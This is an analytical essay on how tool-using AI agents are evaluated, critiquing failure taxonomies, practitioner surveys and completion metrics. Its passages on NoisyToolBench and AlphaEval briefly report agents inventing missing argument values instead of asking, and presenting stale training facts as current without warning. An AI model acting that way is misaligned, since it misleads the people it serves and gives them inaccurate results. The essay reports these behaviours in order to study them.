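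The review's technical category includes both task success and scores for tool calls, such as node F1. A paper that reports only a completion rate therefore gets the same code as one that also scores the choice of tools, so the review can't show how often papers report tool use separately. It also counts analysis of failure rates and recovery from errors as safety, so some of the 53% may be ordinary work on why agents fail.

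Jafari Meimandi and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the industry's claims about productivity are premature because evaluations neglect people, changes over time and the setting in which the agent works. They propose a combined score,

U = w_T T + w_H H + w_R R + w_C C

where T, H, R and C are scores from 0 to 1 for technical performance, human factors, stability over time and fit with the setting, and the weights add up to 1. With their example weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, they calculate that a system with a technical score of 0.9 but only 0.2 for human factors and stability would get 0.55. Those three scores contribute 0.36, so the example assumes a score of 0.76 for fit, which they don't state.

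The combined score covers more than a completion rate, but a developer who sees 0.55 can't tell which part is low. Publishing the four scores separately would be more useful than publishing their sum.

The evidence from real deployments is suggestive at best. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe systems that tested well but disappointed users, including a McDonald's ordering system that once added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. Several of their cases concern chatbots or diagnostic software, not agents that call tools in a loop. They selected the cases to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from them how often systems that test well disappoint users.

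### The Oxford synthesis of failures

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) surveys failures reported in 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks or evaluation frameworks. The three University of Oxford researchers listed more than sixty kinds of error named in these papers and merged them into six clusters.

| Cluster | Papers with this main focus |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | 6 |
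| Planning and meeting several constraints at once | 5 |
| Decline over long tasks | 6 |
| Coordination between agents | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 |
| Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to | 4 |

These counts describe a selection of papers, so they don't show how common each failure is or how many evaluators report tool-use failures separately. The researchers excluded papers that give only a leaderboard score without analyzing errors, and a reader would need those papers to calculate the share of evaluators that report these failures separately. The researchers describe their work as a narrative synthesis, not a formal systematic review.

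Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that tool-use failures are distinct from reasoning failures. They report that errors in tool calls mostly involve function names and arguments, not the agent's understanding of the task, and infer that turning an intention into a call is a source of failure separable from planning and reasoning.

Their evidence shows that these errors are common, but it is weaker on what causes them. One of their main sources, ToolScan, sorts errors into seven types, such as a wrong argument value, a repeated call or an invented function name. All seven describe the calls or their format, and none covers reasoning, so ToolScan can't rule out reasoning as the cause.

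Another of their sources, NoisyToolBench, gives a reason for doubt. It tests agents on requests that lack necessary information and finds that models tend to make up missing values instead of asking for them. Suppose a customer asks for a refund without saying which of several purchases it concerns, and the agent guesses wrong. ToolScan's scheme would probably record an argument error, but the agent's real mistake was acting before asking which purchase the customer meant.

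MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, has no main category for tool use. It attributes about 42% of failures to how people specified the system, 37% to misalignment between agents, and about 21% to poor checking of the work. If an agent sent a tool a wrong argument, an annotator would have had to put the failure under one of these headings. Annotators can agree closely on MAST's labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, but a developer still can't learn from those labels how many failures came from tool use.

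Albayaydh and colleagues take some reassurance from several of the papers having arrived at similar categories independently. This agreement gives their clusters less support than it seems to, because they built the clusters by merging those same categories. At least one match is also doubtful. They link MAST's category for poor checking to their cluster on benchmark validity, but an agent that fails to check its work is a different problem from a benchmark that scores the work wrongly.

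Some of the synthesis's figures are also out of date. It cites an early METR estimate that models complete under 10% of tasks that take a person more than about four hours, but METR later estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

Albayaydh and colleagues recommend several additions to the completion rate, but not a separate count of tool-use failures. One recommendation is to report how often an agent meets each constraint, as well as how often its whole plan succeeds. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning test, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. From such a breakdown, a developer can see which requirements the agent misses, but not whether it misread a price or forgot the budget.

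They do rely on the distinction in their advice to developers. They suggest improving tool descriptions when most failures involve malformed arguments or the wrong tool, and improving how the agent manages its context when failures appear only in longer tasks. A developer needs counts of each kind of failure to follow this advice.

### Asking the people who build agents

Companies rarely publish their internal evaluations, so researchers have to ask for them. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Most of their analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot.

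Far fewer people answered some of the questions. The results on evaluation methods come from only 31 respondents, who could choose several methods. The respondent counts below were calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals were calculated as if the 31 were a random sample.

| Method | Respondents | Share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking by people | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
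| Checking by models | 16 of 31 | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rules | 13 of 31 | 42% | 26% to 59% |

The intervals for models and rules overlap so much that a larger sample could easily reverse their order. Human checking is probably the most common method, and it is often used alongside models. About 12 of the 16 respondents who used models also used human checking, and every interviewed team that used a model as judge combined it with human review.

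These figures may include respondents whose agents were never tested on a set of tasks. The question asked which methods "currently integrated into your system" gave respondents confidence in its output, so a respondent could choose human checking because a person approves each action during normal use. The options for rules also include grammar checks. The options for models include comparing several answers from the same model, so some of the 52% may not use model judges.

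Pan and colleagues also state in their summary that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The question didn't ask which method was the main one, so a team that runs thousands of automated tests and has an expert look at a few results would count towards the 74%.

The interviews are more informative about testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams worked without a benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the system. The other five built their own benchmarks. One wrote its tasks from scratch with experts, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

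Teams had practical reasons for not using a benchmark. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that adapts its agent to every client would need a new benchmark for each one. Some results also arrive too late to guide development. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns about mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients, whereas a coding agent's developers can run tests straight away.

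### Completion when a person checks the work

Human involvement also makes it harder to define a completed run. Of the 60 deployed systems for which respondents answered the question, 68% could take at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Suppose the refund agent proposes a refund on C1, and an employee notices the mistake and changes it to C2. The customer gets the right refund, so the agent and the employee together completed a task that the agent alone would have failed.

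A company could report both how often the task ended correctly and how often the employee accepted the agent's proposal unchanged. The second figure is closer to a benchmark's completion rate if employees check carefully. Each correction is also a convenient place to record whether the agent misread something, sent the wrong value or made a bad decision.

Some teams check only part of the output. In two of the interview cases, a model rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses plus a random sample of the others. This saves work, but a simple count of the mistakes the experts find would be misleading.

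Suppose an agent gives 1,000 responses. The model marks 100 as low-confidence, and experts check these and find 40 wrong. They also check 90 of the other 900 and find 9 wrong. Of the 190 responses they checked, 49 were wrong, or 26%. But 9 wrong in 90 implies about 90 wrong in the full 900, so the best estimate for the agent is 130 wrong responses in 1,000, or 13%.

Counts of failures by source need the same correction. A failed call often leaves an error message, so a model may flag it more easily than a sensible-looking refund on the wrong charge. Failed calls would then be overrepresented among the cases experts see. Giving each failure in the random sample its proper weight (ten, in this example) corrects for this.

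Companies also prevent tool-use failures by limiting what agents can do. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it. Another built simplified versions of its production tools that hide internal details from the agent. These measures make agents safer but make success rates harder to compare, because an agent that can only recommend a refund can't refund the wrong charge, however poorly it uses tools.

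### What the practitioner surveys leave out

Pan and colleagues published all 47 of their survey questions, and none is about whether teams count tool-use failures separately from other failures. The interview outline includes success metrics and evaluation methods, but not this distinction. Some teams may well keep such counts in their logs, but the study contains no data on how many do.

In the most relevant question, respondents ranked five groups of challenges. About 38% of the 29 who answered put "core technical performance" first, and Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. But "core technical performance" also includes speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users, so some respondents may have been thinking of those instead. Even if respondents had clearly chosen reliability, their answers wouldn't show whether agents were failing because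 of poor tool use or poor reasoning.

The sample has other limits. Respondents came from events and an online course connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and from social media and professional networks. The interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas. The question on evaluation methods was in an optional second part of the survey, so the 31 people who answered it were those willing to continue. Pan and colleagues recommend treating their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The data are also a year old, and teams may allow newer models to take more steps on their own.

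The study mentions a larger survey of 1,300 professionals, which LangChain, a maker of software for building agents, ran in 2024. That survey covered motivations and challenges, and it predates most of the agents companies use now.

A smaller survey suggests that many companies have trouble with more basic parts of evaluation. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence that a new model actually improved their product. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and in 19, developers did the testing as a side task. With so few companies, each answer changes a result by almost four percentage points. None of these figures concerns tool use, but a team without criteria for success would have difficulty classifying its failures.

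The same researchers worked with seven companies to turn real requirements into 94 test tasks, such as screening job applications and choosing electronic components at the lowest cost. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, another large gap between harnesses.

Lu and colleagues also examined why agents failed and describe the causes as cognitive. On tasks that required research into recent developments in AI, they attribute about 30% of failures to outdated knowledge. When a search didn't return current information, the model used old facts from its training without warning. In one case, an agent reported the wrong funding round, amount and valuation for a company.

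"Cognitive" is a reasonable label for the decision to present old facts as current, but it is less useful for explaining why the search failed. The search service may have been incomplete (a tool fault), or the agent may have worded its query badly (a tool-use failure). Another 15% of failures came from agents that gave up searching too soon or searched too rigidly. On one such task, GPT-5.2 scored 0 in Claude Code and 0.4 in Codex, which encouraged it to use its tools more.
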